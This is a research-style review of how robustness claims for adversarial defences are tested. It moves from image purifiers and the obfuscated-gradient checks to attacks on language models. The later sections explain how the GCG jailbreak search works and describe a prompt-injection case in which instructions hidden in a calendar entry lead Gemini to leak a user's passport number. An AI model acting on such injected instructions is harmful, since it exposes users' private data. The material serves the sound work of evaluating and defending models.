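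At an attack budget of eight brightness levels, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with better gradients. Another purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. Croce and Hein's standard set of attacks left DiffPure at 63.6%, so it would have missed much of the drop.

Later tests agree. *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients and measured DiffPure at 41% to 46%, depending on its settings. *FlowPure* (2025) describes the robustness of diffusion purifiers as "frequently overestimated". *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, concludes that attacks that differentiate through the whole denoising chain can break image purifiers. It found no published adaptive attack on the two main text purifiers, DiffuseDef and MaskPure. The lack of a published attack is weak evidence that they are robust, because the survey presents such an attack as a straightforward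 next step.

Lee and Kim refuted DiffPure's claimed accuracy, but they still measured 46.84%, about what Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept at the same budget. DiffPure's classifier had only ordinary training, so the idea seems to provide some protection, though nobody can say how much. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, Lee and Kim measured 79.45% for DiffPure, while Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% for their best smoothed classifier. DiffPure's true accuracy could be anywhere below 79.45%, whereas no attack within this budget can push the smoothed classifier below 65.5%, apart from sampling error.

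Without a proof, testing a defence also takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) used about 2,000 GPU-hours to train a stand-in for a diffusion purifier and attack 100 images with it. A second attack, which started from 64 images, ran on two GPUs for two days. The random variation in a diffusion purifier's output also causes some errors without any attack, which makes an attack's success rate harder to interpret.

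Purification works better on perturbations whose maker can no longer respond. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) studies the small perturbations people add to their pictures to stop generative models from editing them. Once someone has published a picture, its perturbation is fixed, and anyone can try to remove it. The paper also tests purifiers on ordinary classification, where they restored much of the accuracy lost to an attack. That attack did not differentiate through the purifier, so the result covers only attackers who are unaware of the defence.

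### What later designers learned

BPDA and EOT are now routine tools, but some designers adopted them without checking that they suited the defence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared purifiers on clean images and found that blurring and JPEG compression change an image little enough for BPDA to approximate them with the identity function, while diffusion purifiers change it too much. BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, therefore made newer purifiers look strong, with DiffPure keeping 81.45% accuracy against it.

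Something similar happened with Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019. It draws several transformations from a pool of 25 and applies them in random order. Five draws would allow about 6.4 million sequences. Raff and colleagues tested it with a form of BPDA in which small networks learned to imitate the transformations. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt the defence and tried that attack on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy was 52%. Accuracy fell to 36% when they treated every transformation as the identity, and to 25% when they used exact gradients wherever these existed. The original attack was weaker partly because its networks could move information by fewer than 11 pixels, while cropping a 224-pixel image can move it much further.

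The university textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) does not reflect this correction. It explains how EOT and identity gradients defeat input transformations, but then lists BaRT among the best defences available in 2023. It also calls the cycle of attacks and defences a dead end and recommends working on certified defences or realistic threats instead.

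Failed defences have been more useful in research on diffusion purifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random draws in advance. It found that they had relied on randomness to misdirect attacks and were poor at removing the perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly weaken or redirect the perturbation. To address this weakness, the 2024 paper trained the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, and robustness improved in its tests.

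### Weak defences in combination

If different weak defences fail on different attacks, a large enough collection of defences might stop most attacks. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, trained a separate classifier for each of 72 transformations of MNIST digits and combined their answers. Against attackers who did not know about the defence, such ensembles often beat adversarial training. Against attackers who knew everything about it, the error rate was usually still 10% to 20% lower than without a defence, and each adversarial example took about five times as long to make. But this test used FGSM, the single-step attack, so it shows little about how the ensemble would do against an attack that searches thoroughly.

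Sitawarin and colleagues gave the idea a harder test, starting from 33 transformations and using an automatic search to find the most robust settings. Against an ordinary EOT attack, the defence kept 71% accuracy on Imagenette. They then reduced the noise in the attack's gradient, partly by averaging the classifier's raw scores over the random draws before computing the loss, and accuracy fell to 6%.

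Combining the transformations with adversarial training worked less well than adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-10 the combination scored 41.3%, up from 29.9% for the transformations alone, but Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training scored 45.3% without them. On Imagenette the combination scored 8.7% and adversarial training alone 37.1%. Sitawarin and colleagues think their training attack was too weak, because it ran for 50 steps while a strong attack on this defence needs more than a thousand. Randomness that makes adversarial examples hard for an attacker to find also makes them hard for the defender to find and train on. The 2018 tests of PixelDefend and thermometer encoding with adversarial training had also found no gain over adversarial training alone.

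Combined defences have done better when a certificate covers the whole system. Denoised smoothing, for example, combines a denoiser, a classifier and a vote. Adversarial training also helps. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, it raised the certified accuracy of a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to 57.6%. A designer can add or remove a part and see how the certified accuracy changes, without wondering whether the attack has merely become less effective. Layered defences for language models have no such certificate.

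### Adversarial examples that nobody can find

Smoothing certificates prove that no adversarial example exists within the certified radius, but security may not require that much. A model with a robust accuracy of zero could still be safe in practice if its adversarial examples were infeasible to find, just as encryption is safe when its keys are infeasible to find.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that such models are possible. They call a classifier computationally robust if no attacker limited to efficient algorithms (those whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem) can fool it much more often than some base rate. To build one, they start with a classifier that an attacker can fool by altering a small part of the input, and add digital signatures:

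1. Whoever creates an input signs it with a secret key, which produces a short code that anyone can check using a matching public key.
2. Each input gets its own pair of keys and carries the public one with it. An error-correcting code spreads out the public key so that replacing it would take more changes than the budget allows.
3. The classifier checks the signature. It rejects the input if the check fails, and otherwise classifies it as before.

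An attacker who alters the content has to forge a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one worked, so the adversarial examples exist. Garg and colleagues also built a learning problem in which the classifier must always give one of two answers. Efficient attackers almost never fool it, while attackers with unlimited computing power can make it wrong about half the time.

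An attacker who can read all of Garg and colleagues' classifier, including its gradients, still has to forge a signature to attack it successfully. The defences broken in 2018 were hard to attack in a much weaker sense. They stopped gradient descent as their designers had run it, which is only one of many efficient algorithms.

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If unlimited attackers can fool a classifier more often than efficient ones can, and an efficient algorithm can generate the inputs, then some problems in NP (those whose solutions are easy to check) must be hard to solve even in typical cases. A designer who claims this kind of robustness is therefore claiming that such hard problems exist, and a failed PGD attack is very little evidence for that.

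Their construction doesn't carry over to ordinary photographs, because the light that reaches a camera from a stop sign has no digital signature. It is still an open question whether any classifier of natural images can be robust in this way. Garg and colleagues suggest looking for certificates that cover only efficient attackers, which might prove more robustness for existing defences than certificates that also cover attackers with unlimited computing power.

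## Can an evaluator tell hidden gradients from real robustness?

An attack may find no adversarial examples because the model is robust or because the attack searches badly. A certificate would settle the question, but most defences have none, so evaluators look for signs that the search has failed. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs in 2018, each a result that a working search should not produce.

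### Five signs of a failing search

1. A single-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so the extra knowledge should never hurt. If it does, the gradients are probably leading the search astray.
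3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. Such an attacker could simply replace the image with a picture of something else.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Random guesses use no information about direction, so a gradient attack that does worse is getting no help from its gradients.
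5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under the small budget is also allowed under the large one, and the extra room should bring more errors within reach.

Random resizing and padding, thermometer encoding, and Ma and colleagues' detector were among the 2018 defences that had shown such signs in their designers' own tests.

When a weaker attack beats a stronger one, the stronger attack must have understated the true risk by at least the difference between their results, because no attack can measure more than the true risk. For the ImageNet network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, a transferred attack beat the white-box one by 9.7 points.

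A strong attack doing better than a weak one does not prove that a defense is robust. The same flaw can hold back both attacks, so both may still greatly understate the true risk.

Even a clear warning sign doesn't always mean that hidden gradients are the cause. An iterative attack can find an adversarial example and still finish on an image that the model classifies correctly, because its code returns the last image instead of the best one. The reported accuracy is still too high, but the remedy is to fix the code. Accuracy that rises with the budget is impossible for a correct attack, while accuracy that stays flat is suspicious but possible, since a model could have very few errors between two distances.

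### Defences that pass the checks

In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) trained networks with random weights to spread their sensitivity evenly over the pixels of an image. On MNIST, one version kept 95.8% accuracy under PGD, a white-box attack, but only 59.8% under a black-box attack, and they acknowledged that it might be obfuscating gradients. On CIFAR-10, the white-box attacks did more damage than the black-box ones, and they concluded that these models did not appear to be obfuscating gradients.

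However, the accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 model under PGD barely changed as the budget grew, falling from 73.2% at 0.015 to 73.0% at 0.07, which is about 18 brightness levels. Over the same range, an adversarially trained network fell from 58.3% to 10.3%. An attack that gains 0.2 points from more than four times the budget has very probably stopped searching effectively. The black-box comparison was also easy to pass, because its examples came from a public collection rather than from a substitute built to resemble the defended model.

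A defence can also pass all five checks and still owe its apparent gains to masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that had used the five signs as a test for randomised defences. One of the eight proposed parametric noise injection, which adds fresh random noise to a network's weights or activations on every run. If $v_i$ is one of these values, the network uses

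$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i\,\eta, \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the values in that layer and the network learns the strength $\alpha_i$ during adversarial training. The designers had reported that the defence showed none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them with ten steps of PGD from five random starting points. They then repeated the attack on the noisy networks using EOT, averaging the gradient over 25 random draws for a ResNet-50 and five for a transformer. They used 100 of ImageNet's classes for the ResNet-50 and all 1,000 for the transformer. The table gives accuracy for the version with one noise strength per layer of weights.

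| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Transformer, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to help all sixteen noisy networks tested, but with averaged gradients, each was less robust than a network with no noise.

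The defence probably passed because its noise weakened the search without stopping it. More steps and larger budgets still lowered accuracy, so every comparison came out in the right order even though the accuracies were several points too high. The five signs work well for detecting a search that has broken down, as in the 2018 defences, but they can miss a smaller error. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks, but warn that even this may not catch every case.

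### A longer checklist

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues gives a much longer list of checks. Some of the most useful put the attack in a situation where the evaluator already knows it should succeed:

- Fix a randomised defence to a single random draw. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working.
- Run any newly invented attack on a model that is known to be broken, or that the evaluator has broken on purpose.
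- Remove the parts meant to provide robustness and keep the rest. If the model still looks robust, the remaining parts are interfering with the attack.
- Allow an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.5. The attacker can then turn any image into the same flat grey, so no model can do better than guessing.

They also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves, and trying attacks that use no gradients. A gradient-free attack should almost never succeed on an image where the gradient attack fails. But this check is weak for randomised models, because the gradient-free attacks of the time worked poorly on them.

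Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defences to satisfy every item, and note that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences then known, did not satisfy them all. They chose each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several earlier evaluations, so a new defence can fail in a way the list does not cover.

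### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack addresses a different weakness in testing, that designers choose the settings of the attacks on their own defences. It runs three gradient attacks and one that only queries the model. It needs no tuning, so anyone who runs it on the same model should get nearly the same result.

RobustBench, the leaderboard built on these attacks, generally accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, make no random draws at test time and run no optimisation loop. These conditions exclude the typical causes of the three kinds of obfuscated gradients described in 2018. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags that its robustness estimate may be too high.

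The project has since slowed down. When Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded the project's code in February 2026, nobody had changed it for eleven months.

AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robustness outside the leaderboard's conditions. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov and Joshi (2024) put a small trainable network in front of an ordinary classifier. The combined model strongly masked its gradients, even though every part was differentiable and none was known to shatter gradients or make them vanish. Query-only attacks partly overcame the masking, but not when Boytsov and Joshi combined several such models and picked among them at random. On CIFAR-10, one of these randomized combinations kept about 91% accuracy under AutoAttack but about 18% under an attack adapted to the defense.

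Boytsov and Joshi's combinations show that a designer can get an excellent AutoAttack score from a model with little robustness, and that checking the design for suspicious parts may not reveal the problem. The combinations don't discredit the leaderboard's ranking, because they break its rule against randomness.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 designers had largely accepted that they should attack their own defences adaptively. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, and lowered the accuracy of every one. Most of the defences added no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen, and all but one group replied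 and agreed that the attacks worked.

The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those the designers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed. Another was to choose the wrong loss for the attack to maximise. If a high loss does not mean a wrong answer, even a perfect search can return images that the model classifies correctly, and better gradients would not help.

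Tramèr and colleagues therefore treat the failures as a problem of method. Much of their paper records their initial guesses about each defence and how they tested those guesses, because earlier papers had shown only the attack that finally worked. They conclude that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### The Sabre dispute

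Four years later, reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, still accepted a defence whose published results included impossible figures. Diallo and Patras's defence, Sabre, filters each input and passes the result to an adversarially trained network. They claimed that on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, it cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11%.

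In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found several of the known warning signs in the defence paper's tables. Accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, where any image can be turned flat grey, the defence supposedly kept about 93% accuracy. On a set of spoken commands, it scored 83.6% with no attack and 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD. GPT-4 identified the last two problems when Carlini gave it the 2019 checklist and a picture of the results, and he confirmed its answers.

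The cause was a misuse of BPDA, which replaces a useless gradient with an approximate one. Sabre's filter already had a useful gradient, but the evaluation code wrapped the filter in BPDA and treated it as the identity function, which discarded that gradient. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy fell to 0%. Diallo and Patras accepted this result and changed the code, but Carlini broke that version and two more.

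| Version | What hid the gradient | Carlini's change to the attack | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA around a filter that didn't need it | Removed BPDA | 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| First revision | A rounding step whose gradient pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA around the rounding | 0% on CIFAR-10, 79% on MNIST |
| Second revision, May 2024 | Rounding to eight levels, with a gradient of zero | Skipped the rounding while searching | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
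| Third revision, June 2024 | Unknown; PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

Sabre's 79% on MNIST is not much of an achievement, because that version turned every pixel black or white, and researchers had reported 87% in 2017 for doing this alone. The first revision's CIFAR-10 result comes from a model that Carlini trained with the published code, because Diallo and Patras had not yet released one. Carlini used their released model for the second revision. Carlini could not explain why the gradients pointed backwards in the last version.

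Before publication, Carlini sent Diallo and Patras the criticisms of their evaluation and printed their reply in full. They made these points:

- Generative models make factual errors and should not judge research papers.
- Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, and ordinary inputs contain some noise too. Accuracy can therefore be higher on attacked inputs.
- The argument about a budget of 0.5 is correct in theory, but does not guarantee that any attack will find the change.
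- Iterative attacks would always beat single-step ones only if they stopped altering inputs that the model already got wrong. The standard implementations do not.
- By "adaptive attacks" they meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input. They left the design of an attack aimed at Sabre to future work.
- Random noise and attacks without gradients were outside their threat model.
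- They used BPDA simply to make sure that the defence was differentiable however someone implemented it.
- Their figures for adversarial training looked low because they had trained with 7 steps of PGD where others used 40.

Carlini answered two of these. He argued that "adaptive attack" already had an accepted meaning and that the paper had not said it was using a different one. He also argued that a white-box threat model includes attacks that don't use gradients, because anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it.

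Diallo and Patras are right that a careless iterative attack can do worse than a single step, but in saying so they concede that their attack was careless and their accuracy figures too high. Their reply about the budget of 0.5 has the same problem. If a successful change certainly exists and the attack misses it, the test has measured the attack's weakness. Stronger filtering might well explain why accuracy rose under PGD, but an attacker can always submit the input unaltered, so accuracy under the worst allowed change can't exceed accuracy with no attack.

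There is also disagreement about what the original experiments contained. By Carlini's account, Diallo and Patras first said rounding was a necessary part of Sabre that they had accidentally left out of the released code. They then released a version without rounding and said it matched the paper. Carlini ran the reference PGD attack on that version and got 100% accuracy, where the paper had reported 93%. So nobody outside the project can say exactly which defence the published figures describe.

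### When the attackers make the mistake

Attackers publish faulty code too. The 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning used an incorrect copy of the defence, and nobody corrected the record for two years. In a more recent case, the designer of the defence found the attacker's error within weeks.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). It feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from the network's intermediate and final layers. It held up against several of the best standard attacks. Attacks on it also produced changes to the image that looked to a person like the target class, which seemed to show that its gradients were meaningful.

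In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, reported that an adaptive attack reduced the defence's accuracy to almost zero. Carlini and Tramèr were among them. Fort tried to reproduce the attack, could not, and then read its code. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes the fault. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, and each round correctly limited its change to 8/255. But it measured that change from the result of the previous round instead of from the original image. After $n$ rounds the total could reach

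$$\|x_n-x\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{8n}{255},$$

or 160/255 after 20 rounds, which is enough to bury the picture in noise. Fort measured about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, close to the formula. Zhang confirmed the error by email in December, and Tramèr apologised in public.

With the error fixed, Zhang and colleagues still cut the defence's accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. Their attack passed only 60% of a "unit test" of its strength, so the true accuracy may be even lower.

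Fort was therefore right that the first attack violated the threat model and that its near-zero result was invalid, but the defence was still much less robust than its designers had reported, as Zhang and colleagues argued. Fort writes in his note that the defence keeps meaningful robustness, and gives a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. That figure is for a larger version that combines all 54 layers of its network, while Zhang and colleagues attacked a simpler one from Fort's public demonstration, so the 14% and the 20% can both be correct. Both are upper estimates, and even the larger version lost more accuracy under Fort's own attack than the original claim would suggest.

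Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked pictures with a short list of possible labels. Most people labeled the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the model had. If such cases were common, they would matter, because the standard test assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. Two selected pictures with a limited choice of labels are not enough to tell how common they are.

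The episode also weakens a form of evidence that attackers had used. Tramèr and colleagues had taken recognisable pictures as a sign that one of their thirteen defences had sound gradients. Here the changes were recognisable, but the gradients still pointed standard attacks in the wrong direction.

Mistakes like Zhang and colleagues' are easy to catch if the attackers publish their adversarial examples. Anyone can measure how much each image differs from the original and run the real defence on it. These checks would have exposed the excessive changes in 2024 and the faulty copy of activation pruning in 2018. A defender's claim that no adversarial example exists has no equally simple check.

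### Can the work be automated?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that the strongest adaptive attacks on image defences have usually come from a person writing and running code. Language models can now write and run code too, so researchers can test Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 implementations of defences from published research code. They started from more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code, most of which they could not get to run. They added 24 defences from an online course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent (a language model that can read files and run programs) gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy on the altered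 images is less than half its clean accuracy.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages, and it got its best result on research code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 51 defences, it got 31 to run correctly on an image, made 22 differentiable, carried out a working single-step attack on 13, and broke 11 (about 21%) with PGD. The agent never found the right fix for a defence whose gradient pointed in no useful direction. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. The cost per defence ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 across the models tested.

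The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and that several agents together broke 37%. The same agents broke 87% of the course exercises, so much of the difficulty of the research defences comes from their messy code. Researchers had already published attacks on some of them, which could have made the task easier, but giving an earlier agent the relevant attack paper hardly helped it. Coding agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so 37% is probably well below what they can do in late 2026.

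At that rate, an agent's failure would say little about a defence. Suppose an evaluator thinks a defence is equally likely to be robust or vulnerable, and that agents break 37% of vulnerable defences. If the agents fail, the probability that it is robust rises only from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.63}\approx 61\%.$$

If agents broke 90% of vulnerable defences, the same failed attack would raise the probability of robustness to 91%. Failed attacks therefore become stronger evidence of robustness as agents get better at breaking vulnerable defences.

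Tramèr and colleagues' claim still holds for a fixed program such as AutoAttack, which runs the same attacks on every model and missed most of the weakness in Boytsov and Joshi's combinations. But agents that read a defence and write a new attack for it have broken more than a third of a varied collection of defences without a person designing each attack, so the claim no longer holds for them. *Claudini* (2026), which used agents to invent better attacks on language models, argues that this kind of automated research should become the minimum test for any defence.

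## Does a failed attack on a language model show robustness?

PGD breaks nearly every undefended image network, so its failure against a defended one is some evidence of robustness. The automated attacks on language models available in early 2023 mostly failed even against chatbots with only ordinary safety training, so their failure against a defended model was little evidence that the defence worked. Attacks have since improved a great deal and broken many defences that once looked strong.

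### Why gradients help less with text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 of them. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot make a token slightly different, and has to swap it for another one. The model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, so a gradient still exists, but it describes the effect of tiny changes to those numbers. Let $e_v$ be the vector that has a one in the place of token $v$ and zeros everywhere else. The gradient's forecast for replacing the token at position $i$ with $v$ is then

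$$L(x_{i\to v}) \;\approx\; L(x) + (e_v - e_{x_i})^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_{x_i}} L(x).$$

A gradient-based token swap uses the slope of the loss at one token to estimate the loss at another, which may be far away. FGSM extrapolates in a similar way on images, but only over a few brightness levels, and PGD can recompute the slope along the way. A text attack can't recompute it partway through a swap because there is no valid input between two tokens.

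Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced an effective attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates. GCG adds 20 tokens to a request that the model would normally refuse and searches for tokens that make the model start to comply. On Llama 2, each step has 640,000 possible single-token swaps. GCG uses the gradient to pick 256 candidates for each position, draws 512 of the resulting 5,120 swaps at random, runs the model on each and keeps the best. Over 500 steps, this takes 256,000 model evaluations for one short string. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues had tested their CIFAR-10 network with twenty steps of PGD.

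Small changes to the search method can greatly affect an attack's success rate. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, differs from GCG mainly in that it chooses one position before each step and tries replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations, AutoPrompt got Llama 2's chat model to produce an exact harmful string in 3% of cases, compared with 57% for GCG. Two other gradient-based methods scored 0%. An evaluator with only the three older methods would have wrongly concluded that the model was almost immune.

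### The case that simple defences are worth more here

Weak attacks on language models could benefit defenders. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested several simple defences against GCG in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* and found that some worked much better than similar defences had on images.

One was a filter on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

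$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

GCG's strings are gibberish with very high perplexity, and the filter caught practically all of them. Jain and colleagues then adapted the attack by adding perplexity to its loss. On images, an attacker can often satisfy two goals at once, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2017 when they fooled classifiers and detectors together. Here the search could not easily find strings that both passed the filter and broke the model. When perplexity had enough weight in the loss for strings to pass the basic filter nearly every time, only about 20% passed a stricter version that checks ten tokens at a time, and any more weight made the attack useless.

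Cutting the string from 20 tokens to ten helped the attacker. The shorter strings worked on the model 52% of the time, and 32% of them passed the stricter filter. If the two outcomes were unrelated, about one attempt in six would both pass the filter and work on the model. The filter was therefore far from perfect, even against this attack. The stricter version also blocked about 9% of ordinary requests.

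Another defence had a second model paraphrase each request before it reached the chatbot. This cut GCG's success rate against Vicuna, an open chatbot, from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack, but it also lowered the measured quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10% to 15%. Jain and colleagues also showed, with one example, that an attacker who knows the paraphraser can make it copy the adversarial string unchanged. Randomly splitting tokens into smaller pieces lowered the success rate on Vicuna only to 52%, and made the model slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that came with no attack.

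Adversarial training hardly helped. Computing a single GCG string can take hours, so Jain and colleagues could not train on GCG strings the way Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples. They trained on human-written attacks instead, and GCG's success rate changed by no more than about one percentage point.

They argued that there is little reason to limit how far an attacker may change a chatbot's input, because nobody inspects it to see whether it looks natural. They proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget instead. By their estimate, GCG already takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, so a defence that multiplies the computation again might be worth having. They also called white-box robustness "only an aspirational goal", because anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, without needing a jailbreak.

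The argument about retraining is strong for jailbreaks of open models. It does not cover prompt injection, where the attacker wants to misdirect a model run by someone else. The argument about computation is weaker, and Jain and colleagues acknowledged that text attacks might or might not improve. Their example of an image defence that might be protected only by the computation it requires was DiffPure, and Lee and Kim's stronger attack refuted its claimed accuracy the same year.

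The perplexity filter also succeeded largely because of the kind of attack it faced. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a similar filter on Google's Gemini 2.0 against attacks that included text written by other language models, which reads like normal prose and has normal perplexity. With the filter set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, although nobody had adapted it to the filter.

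### Tests with a known answer

A few months before Jain and colleagues' paper, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) measured how weak text attacks were. The researchers used two older methods, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make language models produce toxic phrases. ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an early model with no safety training, but neither method got above 8% on Vicuna. The low rate could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were too weak to expose its vulnerabilities.

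Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed a way to tell these apart for image defences in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). The evaluator builds test cases in which an adversarial example certainly exists and checks whether the attack finds it. For one defence that relied on a detector, they found that the original attack had ignored the detector. Their replacement attack solved 99% of the test cases and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

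For text, Carlini and colleagues built such cases by brute force. They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different strings of tokens in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", the model nearly always produces "Obama", but a few strings make it produce something else, such as a closing bracket. An attack passed a test if it found any string that produced the rare token. ARCA passed 11.1% of the tests and GBDA passed 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they passed only 30.6% and 9.5%.

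When an attack this weak fails, it gives almost no evidence that the model is robust. If we repeat the calculation for the coding agents with 11.1% in place of 37%, a failed attack raises the probability that a model is robust from 50% to only about 53%. The 11.1% is only a rough guide to ARCA's success rate against a vulnerable chatbot, because the tests did not involve jailbreaks. The true rate was probably lower, since GPT-2 is easier to attack.

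Carlini and colleagues had a second reason to distrust the failures. Some chatbots also accept pictures, which they convert into the same kind of numbers that represent tokens. When the researchers ran PGD on the picture, all four models they tried produced the toxic text every time. This proves that some inputs to the language model lead to harmful output, but not that any text does, because a picture may produce numbers that no sequence of tokens can. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better text attack would succeed. GCG appeared the next month and got Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests.

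Jain and colleagues used GCG, a much stronger attack than ARCA. But they did not check whether their adapted version could find fluent adversarial strings where some were known to exist. It may therefore have failed against the perplexity filter because it searched poorly, and the success of fluent attacks on Gemini makes that more likely.

### When a defence gives the search a poor signal

The closest parallel to obfuscated gradients in this literature also comes from the Gemini tests. Shi and colleagues set up Gemini 2.0 as an assistant that could read and edit a user's calendar. The attacker hid instructions in a calendar entry, and the attack succeeded if Gemini called a function that passed on the user's (fictional) passport number. They tested eight defences, including the perplexity filter, paraphrasing, and a warning added to the prompt.

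None of the three automated attacks used gradients. In two of them, language models wrote candidate texts and revised them according to how Gemini responded. The third added random tokens and kept those that made the desired response more likely. Shi and colleagues ran two versions of each attack. In the non-adaptive version, they optimised the text against undefended Gemini and then tried it on the defended model. In the adaptive version, they optimised it against the defended model.

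The adaptive version did at least as well as the non-adaptive one in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence. In the other eight, the version that ignored the defence did better than the one designed to overcome it. Athalye and colleagues had listed a similar reversal, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, as a sign that the attack's search was failing. Shi and colleagues suspect something "analogous to 'gradient obfuscation'". If they are right, the defended model was still open to attack, but the optimiser had a noisy or uneven score to follow.

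If they are right, the problem is wider than gradient masking. Any search needs some signal that one attempt is closer to success than another, and a defence can spoil that signal without removing the weakness. The signal is already poor in prompt injection, because the model either makes the function call or does not. Shi and colleagues found it hard even to rank near misses, such as a call to the right function with a placeholder instead of the passport number.

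They did not test this explanation. Chance may account for some of the eight cases, because the searches involve random choices and each search on the undefended model had produced fewer than 20 finished texts. Either way, an evaluator can guard against the problem by running both versions and reporting the better result, much as the 2019 guide to evaluating image defences recommended.

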